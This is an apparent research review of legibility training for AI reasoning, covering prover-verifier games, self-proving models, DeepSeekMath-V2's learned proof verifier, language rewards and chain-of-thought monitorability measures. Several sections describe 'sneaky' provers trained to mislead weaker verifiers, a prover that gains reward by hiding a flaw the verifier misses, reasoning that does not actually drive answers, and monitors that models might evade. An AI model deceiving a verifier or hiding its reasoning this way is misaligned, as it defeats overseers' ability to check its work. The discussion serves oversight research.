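Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need to know how the model reached it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the term "verifiability without transparency" to mean that a user can check the argument for a claim without knowing how the model produced the claim. Kirchner and colleagues argued that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. But an overseer may also want to know whether the solver found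 a leaked answer key or was pursuing some other aim, and a valid proof written afterwards by another model could hide either.

The solver's own text isn't a reliable guide to its reasoning either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding them only for correct answers. They cut each chain of thought short at successive points to see whether the model's answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. On 18, the answer hardly depended on the reasoning by the end of training, which suggests that the model had settled on an answer before writing any reasoning.

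The two-model design at least keeps the solver's original text, so an overseer can read it alongside the translator's version. Because the solver is frozen before the translator's training begins, training for readable proofs puts no optimisation pressure on the solver's reasoning. A developer who later trained the solver on the translator's success would lose that advantage.

### Proving answers to a fixed verifier

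In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a program that people have written and analysed mathematically, rather than to a learned verifier. Their paper first appeared in May 2024, two months before OpenAI's.

In this approach, the verifier must reject a wrong answer to any question with high probability, however powerful or dishonest the model is. The model only has to do well on average, and its "verifiability" is the share of typical questions on which it convinces the verifier. If that share is β, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then at least β − s of the model's answers are correct. The verifier's guarantee mainly helps someone with one particular question. They can't tell from a model's 90% accuracy whether its answer is right, but an accepted proof almost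 settles it.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of multipliers. For 12 and 30, the answer is 6 and the multipliers can be −2 and 1, because 12 × (−2) + 30 × 1 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The only remaining check is that 6 divides both numbers.

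| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with some working included | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces its own proofs and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This needs no example proofs, but it was slow. In one run, raising verifiability from 40% to about 79% took four million training steps. Training that included working was much more efficient, taking 100,000 steps. The working was the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding the multipliers, and a simple filter removed it before the proof reached the verifier. As in Kim and Lee's system, the model could work things out in one text and submit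 another. Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, a very small legibility tax, though on a task it had almost mastered.

The experiment's task is much simpler than the proofs and programs that people struggle to check. It uses only one round, in which the verifier sends no queries. The proof that imitation training succeeds assumes a well-behaved mathematical objective, which neural networks generally don't have. More fundamentally, someone has to write a sound verifier for each kind of question. This is feasible for greatest common divisors and formal mathematics, but nobody can write a program that reliably checks whether an essay's argument is correct.

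Amit and colleagues write that the AI field has since "widely adopted" their reinforcement learning method in the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Both methods reward a model when a program accepts its output. But if the program only compares the final answer with a key, this is correctness-only training, which made solutions harder to read in OpenAI's experiment. Paradise (2026), a co-author, was more cautious in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists the topic as "RLVF adoption (sort of)", using the initials of the paper's name for the method.

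### Questioning a prover over several rounds

In the 2024 game, the prover sends only one message. Its designers expected that letting the verifier ask questions would make training far more efficient, and complexity theory gives a reason to think questions help. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the two, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. If the networks have different structures, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing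 right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study games in which the verifier learns what to ask. They also find that Anil and colleagues' proof that equilibria match valid proof systems in the one-message game depends on restricting the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, neither property guarantees the other. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the match with a game that runs over several rounds and scores the players on their worst-case performance instead of their average. This makes the theorem stronger but harder to apply, because training on a finite set of examples normally improves average performance.

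The researchers tried several versions of the game on two tasks. In the first, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. When the verifier could ask several rounds of questions, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while the one-message game brought no improvement. However, the task is well suited to questions, because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other.

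The second task was closer to practical oversight. A verifier based on GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from provers based on the stronger GPT-4o. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming problems with human-written solutions and used GPT-4o-mini to plant a subtle bug in half of the solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. They then trained the provers and verifier for eight rounds. Every version of the game did better than a verifier trained alone, and the multi-round versions with one or two cooperating provers did best, improving accuracy by about 11%.

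Part of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. The training used only exchanges in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which made the lone verifier increasingly reluctant to accept any program. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while average accuracy in the games changed little. However, using true labels reduced the share of programs on which the verifier failed every time, in all versions of the game. This share is arguably the better measure for safety, because an attacker would look for those programs.

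Hammond and Adam-Day train provers to discuss existing code rather than to write clearer code, so their experiment is closer to debate than to legibility training. They warn that their methods are far from ready to ensure safety in complex applications, and that training a strong model to mislead a weaker one could produce systems that are good at manipulating people. A grant from OpenAI's superalignment programme helped pay for the research, and Hammond and Adam-Day thank Kirchner and McAleese for discussions, so OpenAI's effort had some influence outside the company after the team closed.

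More recent models still have trouble convincing a strict verifier. Shu and colleagues built 100 tasks in which a model must prove a claim to a program under fixed rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models they ran repeatedly, passed 62 on average, including 21 of the 40 that require several rounds. Practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or the available tools, contributed to 44% of its failures on the multi-round tasks. In eight of these tasks, it found the right method but still failed, which suggests that solving a problem and proving the solution to a checker are partly separate skills. The scores depend partly on a ten-minute limit and on the selection of tasks, since the researchers discarded any that all the weaker models could solve. They did not test whether training on such tasks makes a model's ordinary answers easier to read.

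### What later research has and has not repeated

Set beside the original experiment, the main academic training studies vary the verifier and the task, but none includes human readers.

| Study | Verifier | Task | Known answers needed? | Human readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Learned | Grade-school maths | Yes | Yes |
| Amit and colleagues | Fixed program | Greatest common divisors | Only for imitation | No |
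| Hammond and Adam-Day | Learned | Graphs, Python programs | Yes | No |
| Kim and Lee | Learned | Grade-school maths | Yes | No |

The ordinary game that Kim and Lee ran as a baseline is the closest thing to a replication of OpenAI's experiment. It reproduced the legibility tax, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell late in each round, as it had at OpenAI. But Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training algorithms, changed the reward, and told the sneaky prover the true answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment exactly, because the company never disclosed the precise sizes of its models. Further variations should be easier, because all three academic groups have published their code. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) borrows the idea more loosely. It uses helpful and sneaky roles for a model that searches for evidence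 on behalf of another, but it adds noise to the evidence instead of training an adversary.

Harder material has appeared mostly in studies that measure legibility without training for it. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave weaker models the opening portions of each and recorded how often those models could then finish the problem. The more accurate reasoning models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helping weaker models. This fits OpenAI's finding that higher accuracy can come with lower legibility, but there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate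 and ranked first for helping weaker models. The researchers used only chains of thought that had led to correct answers, so the main measure doesn't show whether a weaker reader could catch a mistake.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that the tax can be avoided even without a second model. They rewarded small models for correct answers and for reasoning that both affected the answer and contained enough for another model to recover it. These models were as accurate as those trained only for correctness. But the test is much easier to pass than the 2024 one. A strong model checked the reasoning, no sneaky prover tried to fool it, and Yu and colleagues themselves call the measure permissive because a text can pass with steps missing.

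Researchers have found it harder to remove the need for known answers. Amit and colleagues' reinforcement learning works without them, but only where someone can write a sound verifier. The other two groups still use an answer key or test cases to decide which outputs are correct. None of the three groups tested whether legibility carries over to questions without known answers. Outside universities, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has trained verifiers to grade written mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough.

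The biggest gap is that none of these studies checked whether training against a small model also helps human readers, as it did at OpenAI. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) did ask 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 harder, competition-level maths problems. Each student saw eight answers with a justification and eight without, which gives 152 judgements of justified answers, compared with nearly 16,000 judgements in OpenAI's main study. The purpose was to find out which language models could stand in for human judges, and the answers did not come from a model trained to be legible.

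Zhang and colleagues model the human theoretically, as a verifier who makes mistakes, and show that longer reviews have a drawback. For example, if a conference schedule breaks one of its ten requirements and a reader checks one requirement at random each time, 20 checks will all miss the problem about 12% of the time. If the reader also makes a mistake on 2% of checks and wrongly rejects the schedule whenever that happens, a perfect schedule would survive all 20 checks only about 67% of the time. More checks would therefore catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones. Clearer explanations could ease this trade-off by making each check more reliable, but experiments are needed to measure how much they help. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used language models in place of people.

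Kim and Lee's system would suit such an experiment because it produces two versions of the same solution. Researchers could show some people the solver's text and others the translation, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and measure how many errors each group catches. If readers of the translations accepted more correct solutions and also caught more mistakes, the translator would have improved legibility without reducing accuracy. If they accepted more solutions whether right or wrong, it would have learned to persuade them.

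## Learned verifiers in the training of mathematical models

In large-scale development, the closest known method to the 2024 one is DeepSeek's training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model released in November 2025. Like OpenAI's experiment, it rewards a model for writing solutions that a learned verifier accepts. But DeepSeek's verifier is about as strong as the prover, and the company wanted to make more proofs correct rather than easier for people to check. OpenAI reportedly also trains models with a learned grader, called a "universal verifier", but no public evidence connects it to the company's 2024 paper.

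### Teaching a model to grade proofs

Correctness-only training compares a model's final answer with a key, but a proof usually has no final answer to compare. The problem already states the conclusion, so a grader has to check the argument. Paying people to do this is slow and expensive. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

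Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often marked proofs as valid despite obvious flaws. People can find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution, so the researchers set out to train a verifier to do the same.

They collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of maths contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then graded a sample on three levels:

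- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a grade. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its grade and the experts' grade, provided its output follows the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives full marks even if the flaws it lists do not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on verifier analyses that experts had scored, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the grade. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade supported only by nonexistent flaws receives no reward.

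The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after this change, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced those scores, and the verifier had just been trained to score well with it. Scores from experts would have been stronger evidence. The meta-verifier also considers only the flaws that the verifier lists. If the verifier finds nothing wrong with a terrible proof, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat its analysis of errors as reasonable, so only the comparison with the experts' grade penalises a missed flaw.

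### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The simplest way to use the verifier is to make its grade the prover's reward. But when Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore trained it on both tasks. The prover writes a proof, then a self-analysis under the same grading rules, and receives:

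reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M

P is the verifier's grade for the proof. A is the accuracy of the prover's grade for itself, which is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's grade. M is the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis. A response in the wrong format gets nothing. If M is 1 throughout, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
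| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A better proof always increases the reward most, but a prover that has failed still gets a higher reward if it admits the failure. It can also increase its reward by fixing the flaws it finds before submitting the final version, which is the behavior DeepSeek wanted to encourage.

However, the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier gives 1 to a proof in which the prover has detected a fatal flaw, the prover gets 0.76 for reporting the flaw and grading itself 0, but 1 for omitting the flaw and claiming the proof is perfect. Training therefore teaches the prover to predict the verifier's score, which amounts to honesty only when that score is right.

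### How harder proofs become training data

As the prover improves, its mistakes get subtler and a single reading by the verifier is more likely to miss them. Those are the proofs from which the verifier has most to learn, but they are also the slowest for people to label. DeepSeek automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier examines the report several times, and the report stands if most of these checks confirm it.
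3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade that any analysis gave, the proof receives that grade. If no reported flaw survives, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The automatic labelling procedure relies on the idea that confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. It completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

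Checking a proof repeatedly helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. A proof with a flaw that the verifier can never detect will pass every check and enter the training data as correct. The next verifier would then learn to accept that kind of mistake more confidently. Occasional labels from outside experts would be the obvious protection, but the final rounds did not use them.

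DeepSeek's training produced one network that can both grade and write proofs. In each round, the company trained the verifier first and then started the prover from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a version of the model that combined both skills.

### Competition results

DeepSeek tested the finished model on recent competitions, and experts graded its highest-scoring proofs.

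| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human competitor scored 90.

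These scores took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the analyses, favouring analyses that had found flaws, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. The proofs of all the fully solved problems passed. On the others, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. That may be more useful to someone checking the output than an extra solved problem, because they can go straight to the gap.

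Some of the other results deserve less weight. DeepSeek reports that its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and that its proofs improved over repeated revisions. DeepSeek graded both with its own verifier, which its model, unlike its competitors, had been trained to satisfy.

### How the method differs from the 2024 experiment

| | OpenAI's 2024 experiment | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
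|---|---|---|
| Verifier's strength | About a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation in the main runs | Same base model as the prover |
| Sneaky prover | Yes | No |
| Source of correctness labels | Answer key | Experts, later an automatic procedure |
| Tests on readers | 75 contractors with 45 seconds per solution | None; experts graded correctness |

The verifier's strength matters most for legibility. A weak verifier can reliably recognise a correct solution only if it can follow the reasoning, so the prover has to take small, plain steps. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. That run was the closest of theirs to DeepSeek's design.

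DeepSeek does have a written standard for a good solution, which the 2024 experiment lacked. It prompts the model for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow" and gives full marks only to proofs whose steps are "clearly demonstrated". Kirchner and colleagues prescribed no structure and left readability to emerge from the game. An explicit rule might provide some of the benefit of a weak verifier, but Shao and colleagues did not test this.

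DeepSeek's method has no sneaky prover, so its verifier learns only from mistakes made by a model trying to write good proofs, and its resistance to deliberate deception is unknown. The advantage is that DeepSeek never had to train a model to mislead. But its prover can still learn to do so, because a wrong proof that fools the verifier gets the same reward as a correct one. OpenAI's team could use the answer key to penalise a convincing wrong solution immediately, while DeepSeek has to wait until the next verifier catches it.

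DeepSeek's source of labels is an advance because its system trains on problems that have no answer to look up. DeepSeek still needed experts at the start to grade proofs and judge the verifier's analyses.

### Why a verified proof can still be hard to read

A strong verifier can keep track of unfamiliar notation over many pages and fill in a missing step that would stop most readers. DeepSeek's formula has no term for length or for the effort of checking. A proof that only a specialist could follow therefore gets the same score of 1 as a proof that anyone could follow, as long as neither leaves out anything the verifier requires.

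Repeated checking widens the gap between the reliability of a machine's verdict and that of a person's own check. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained, like DeepSeek's, with a meta-verifier's judgement as its reward. The verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it correct, because errors in difficult proofs are "often plausible and intricate" and some readings will miss them. If each reading had an even chance of spotting a flaw, eight independent readings would all miss it only once in 256 cases, while an equally perceptive person who read the proof once would miss it half the time.

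Shao and colleagues suggest using the effort needed to find a genuine flaw as a rough measure of a proof's quality. This makes sense for ranking honest attempts, since a proof with a glaring mistake is usually worse than one with a small gap. But it works against legibility, because it rates a proof higher when its flaw is harder to find, and a sneaky prover is trained to produce such flaws.

The proofs from OpenAI's experimental IMO model show that a proof can be correct but hard to read. The model solved five of the six problems in July 2025, and three former medallists graded each proof and unanimously judged it correct. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Alex Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and said his small team "didn't optimize as hard for human readability", although OpenAI knew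 how to do it. His colleague Noam Brown, who majored in maths, said he couldn't grade the proofs himself.

Brown said the team had considered publishing versions rewritten by ChatGPT, which he called still correct and a little more readable, but chose the originals for transparency. Such rewriting resembles Kim and Lee's translator without the special training. It makes sense if readability is a matter of presentation, as both researchers seem to assume. Oversight needs more than better presentation, because rewriting can also make a wrong proof more persuasive. Brown himself recalled professors complaining that earlier reasoning models gave "very convincing but wrong" answers, which they had to search for errors such as a flipped inequality.

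### The reports of a "universal verifier"

In August 2025, amid coverage of OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-5, the press began to describe a learned grader in the company's training. The Information's *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5* cited two people who said most of the gains OpenAI had published for its o3 model disappeared when the company turned it into a chat product. Researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help.

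The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's reporting, says OpenAI increasingly relied on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated the quality of a model's responses, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. It says OpenAI had also used the verifier for the IMO model. The article doesn't say how large the verifier was, what criteria it used, or whether it rewarded clarity.

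OpenAI researchers have confirmed some of the surrounding facts. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the IMO team, said the project involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", and that she and others were applying this beyond maths. She also said it was "not in GPT‑5" but that the team was excited to build it into future models. Jerry Tworek, also of OpenAI, said the reinforcement learning system behind the IMO result had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, according to The Decoder. These statements establish that OpenAI had some way of grading open-ended work, but in them neither researcher used the name "universal verifier" or explained how the grading worked. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the training of its reasoning models in general terms, as reinforcement learning that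 teaches them to think before they answer.

The supposed connection with the 2024 paper comes from outside the company. In *proverestimator's shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator proverestimator asked whether the verifier might resemble prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks an argument into claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true, and mentioned in passing a similarity to OpenAI's prover–verifier games. The question was based on press reports, and the resemblance is too general to show that the verifier came from that work. A grader of written answers could equally have developed from OpenAI's critic models, or from the older practice of training a model to predict people's ratings. Establishing a closer link would require evidence of a deliberately weak verifier or a sneaky prover, and neither the press nor OpenAI's researchers have described one.

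Akkus's *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* argues that the IMO result is more likely explained by calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, than by a universal verifier. The published IMO outputs contain remarks such as "seems hard", and the model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Akkus takes this as strong evidence against the verifier theory, because the model seems to have judged its own progress without consulting a verifier. The evidence is weaker than Akkus claims because the two explanations are compatible. A verifier that OpenAI used only in training wouldn't appear in the model's later output, and DeepSeek's system shows how training with a verifier can produce self-assessment.

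OpenAI's work on grading open-ended outputs is documented, but the universal verifier is known only from reports. Its design is unknown, as is whether it draws on the 2024 paper.

### Later evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both companies have since faced a harder test of their checking in research-level mathematics. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own unpublished research, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for problems like these, "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably right. They also found an error in one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, so whatever internal checks OpenAI used had missed it.

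Google DeepMind's entrant was Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions. Aletheia also solved, without human help, four open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this process as happening while Aletheia works on a problem, when checking a draft can improve the answer without changing the model. This description doesn't show whether Google DeepMind also used a learned grader to reward proofs in training or, if it did, whether that grader rewarded clarity.

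By August 2026, OpenAI was releasing results on ten open problems with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The certificates settle correctness without a learned grader, but a person who wants to follow the argument still needs a readable version.

### Which of these count as legibility training

When two proofs are equally correct but one is much easier for a less capable reader to check, legibility training gives the easier proof a higher reward. Training for correctness with a learned judge rewards both equally, even if the judge is excellent and writes clear comments.

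The 2024 experiment passes this test because its verifier was the less capable reader. The training in *AdvancedMathBench* fails it because it rewards analysing proofs better, not making them easier to analyse. Aletheia's loop also fails because it runs at the time of use rather than during training. OpenAI's universal verifier can't be classified on the public evidence. Wei's remarks about readability suggest that the IMO model, which was reportedly trained with it, was rewarded for correctness by a learned judge. But a grader that rates creative writing could well reward clarity in other tasks, and nobody outside the company knows whether this one does.

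DeepSeekMath-V2 is the borderline case. Two parts of its reward favour proofs that are easier to check. The grading rules take away half the marks for omitted details, and the self-analysis earns credit for pointing out flaws that a reader would otherwise have to find. Read literally, the definition makes this legibility training to a small degree. But a strong model decides which details are necessary and which flaws count, so the reward stops favouring readability once that model can follow the proof, which may be well before most people can. DeepSeekMath-V2 is better understood as training for correctness with a learned judge, and its medals are not evidence that training against a verifier makes proofs easier for people to check.

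## Readability rewards and written rules in developers' training

Frontier developers sometimes train for readability, but their documented objectives are much weaker than checkability. The clearest example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which came ten months before DeepSeek's proof-writing model and describes a reasoning model rewarded for keeping its chain of thought in one language. The relevant aims that OpenAI and Anthropic have published mostly concern the work people see, and how much weight those aims carry in training is unknown.

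### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, which a program could check, and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither part depended on how readable the reasoning was.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. OpenAI's team had found that training only for correctness made solutions to grade-school problems less readable, and DeepSeek now had a similar result on much harder problems.

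DeepSeek made two changes for R1. Before reinforcement learning began, it trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. It then added a language reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is English, a chain of thought with 180 English words and 20 Chinese words scores 0.9, because 90% of its words are in English. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning problems and general requests.

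The effect of the language reward depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. The training algorithm takes each attempt's total reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all four attempts have the correct format, so the format reward makes no difference.

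| Answer | Words in the target language | Total reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Right | 70% | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 100% | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | 70% | 0.7 | −1.25 |

Correctness outweighs language here, so training reinforces the right answer in mixed languages and discourages the wrong answer in clean English. If all four answers were right, the language share would determine which ones training reinforced, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify small differences in that share. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems that the model always solves or never solves.

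### The cost in performance

DeepSeek tested the effect of the readability reward by training a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, with and without it. The model's language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer the more readable text.

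This is a small legibility tax in a loose sense, since training traded some accuracy for readability rather than for checkability. The test covered only one small model and measured language consistency and benchmark scores, not whether readers understood the reasoning better.

Other studies disagree about whether keeping a model's reasoning in one language lowers its performance. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that a language-consistency reward reduces drift from the target language, but that a trade-off with performance persists. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues used prompts instead of training to make models reason in the user's language, which made the reasoning more readable but lowered accuracy. However, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek's result with a study by Xie and colleagues,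 who found that responses without mixed languages were more accurate on logic tasks.

These findings may be compatible. A model that reasons best in English probably loses little when the target language is English, and more when it is a language the model has seen less often. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes the drift partly to the dominance of English in the underlying models, which fits this explanation.

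### Why one language is not enough

A reader who knows only English can't check reasoning that is half in Chinese, so a consistent language is useful, but it is only a minimal requirement. DeepSeek's formula counts words individually, so the score doesn't depend on their order, whether steps are missing or whether the reasoning is true. A wrong solution in fluent English gets the same language reward as a right one, but a solution is checkable only if a verifier can tell whether it is right.

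The formula can give a perfect language score to unreadable text. A comment in the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes a phrase typical of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." The phrase would get a perfect score because every word is English. The commenter thinks o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded it for staying close to the way people write. This is an outsider's guess about o3's training, but it matches what happened to R1-Zero.

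### How unreadable the reasoning is

One widely discussed measurement of illegible reasoning has not held up well. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times and had GPT-4o grade the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text. The average score was 4.3, and many of the chains of thought were gibberish.

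The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again but used a different company to host the model.

| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the model's reasoning had been least readable on the first host, 78% of that host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. This suggests that the first host was running the model badly. Jose agreed that the original results were contaminated and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

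Jose still thought some of the findings were interesting. A separate test of 100 questions, each attempted 100 times, had found very little overall correlation between legible reasoning and correct answers. Jose also pointed out that unreadable reasoning could help a model even if readable reasoning would help it more. The dispute leaves little support for the idea that R1's reasoning is often gibberish. But neither run included R1-Zero, so the results don't show that the language reward keeps R1's reasoning readable.

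A cheaper and more general measure comes from Google DeepMind. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a strong language model read a chain of thought and give it two grades from 0 to 4:

- Legibility: whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning.
- Coverage: whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer, apart from trivial steps.

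The same text can get very different scores for legibility and coverage. Clear reasoning in Chinese gets 0 for legibility if the question was in English, but it can still get 4 for coverage because a translator would find every step.

The researchers tested the grader by damaging good chains of thought. When they encoded the text or replaced its words with nonsense, legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less. When they removed steps, coverage scores fell. They then graded five models on difficult science, maths and puzzle questions.

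| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

R1 was the only one of the five models that the grader found switching languages, so the language reward had not completely stopped the switching. Most other legibility deductions were for repetitive or convoluted reasoning. No chain of thought scored below 2.

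These near-perfect scores are encouraging for anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning, but they don't show that a reader could check it. Emmons and colleagues graded only chains of thought that had led to correct answers, so they didn't test whether a reader could spot an error. They also used a strong model in place of a human reader. Reasoning that is easy to follow can still be of little help to a weaker reader. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, scored 99.7% for legibility here but came near the bottom in Roytburg and colleagues' test of how much a model's reasoning helps weaker models.

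Emmons and colleagues present their measure as an early warning, to use alongside tests in which a model deliberately tries to evade a monitor. They caution that it may overestimate how monitorable models are in practice, because nobody yet knows all the ways reasoning can become unreadable outside benchmarks.

### Private reasoning and a readable answer

A developer can also make only the answer readable and leave the reasoning rough. Reasoning models since OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) have generally kept reasoning and answer separate, so a developer can show only the answer to a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model then gives higher scores to clearer or more useful answers, regardless of how the reasoning reads.

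DeepSeek documented this arrangement for R1. Its helpfulness grader assessed only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. But a second grader checked both the reasoning and the summary for harmful content, and the language reward applied directly to the reasoning. Even grading only the answer can affect the reasoning, because training adjusts the model's whole output when an answer scores well.

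This is a partial version of Kirchner and colleagues' proposal to use separate models for reasoning and rewriting. A reasoning model does both with a single network, but it can reason before it explains, so its answer can be clear even when its working is messy.

But ordinary preference training doesn't specifically reward answers for being easy to check, because it has no weak verifier or sneaky prover. People may prefer a short, confident answer that leaves out the details they would need to find a mistake. The 2024 game avoided relying on such preferences, and OpenAI saw its reduced need for human judgements about legibility as a significant advantage.

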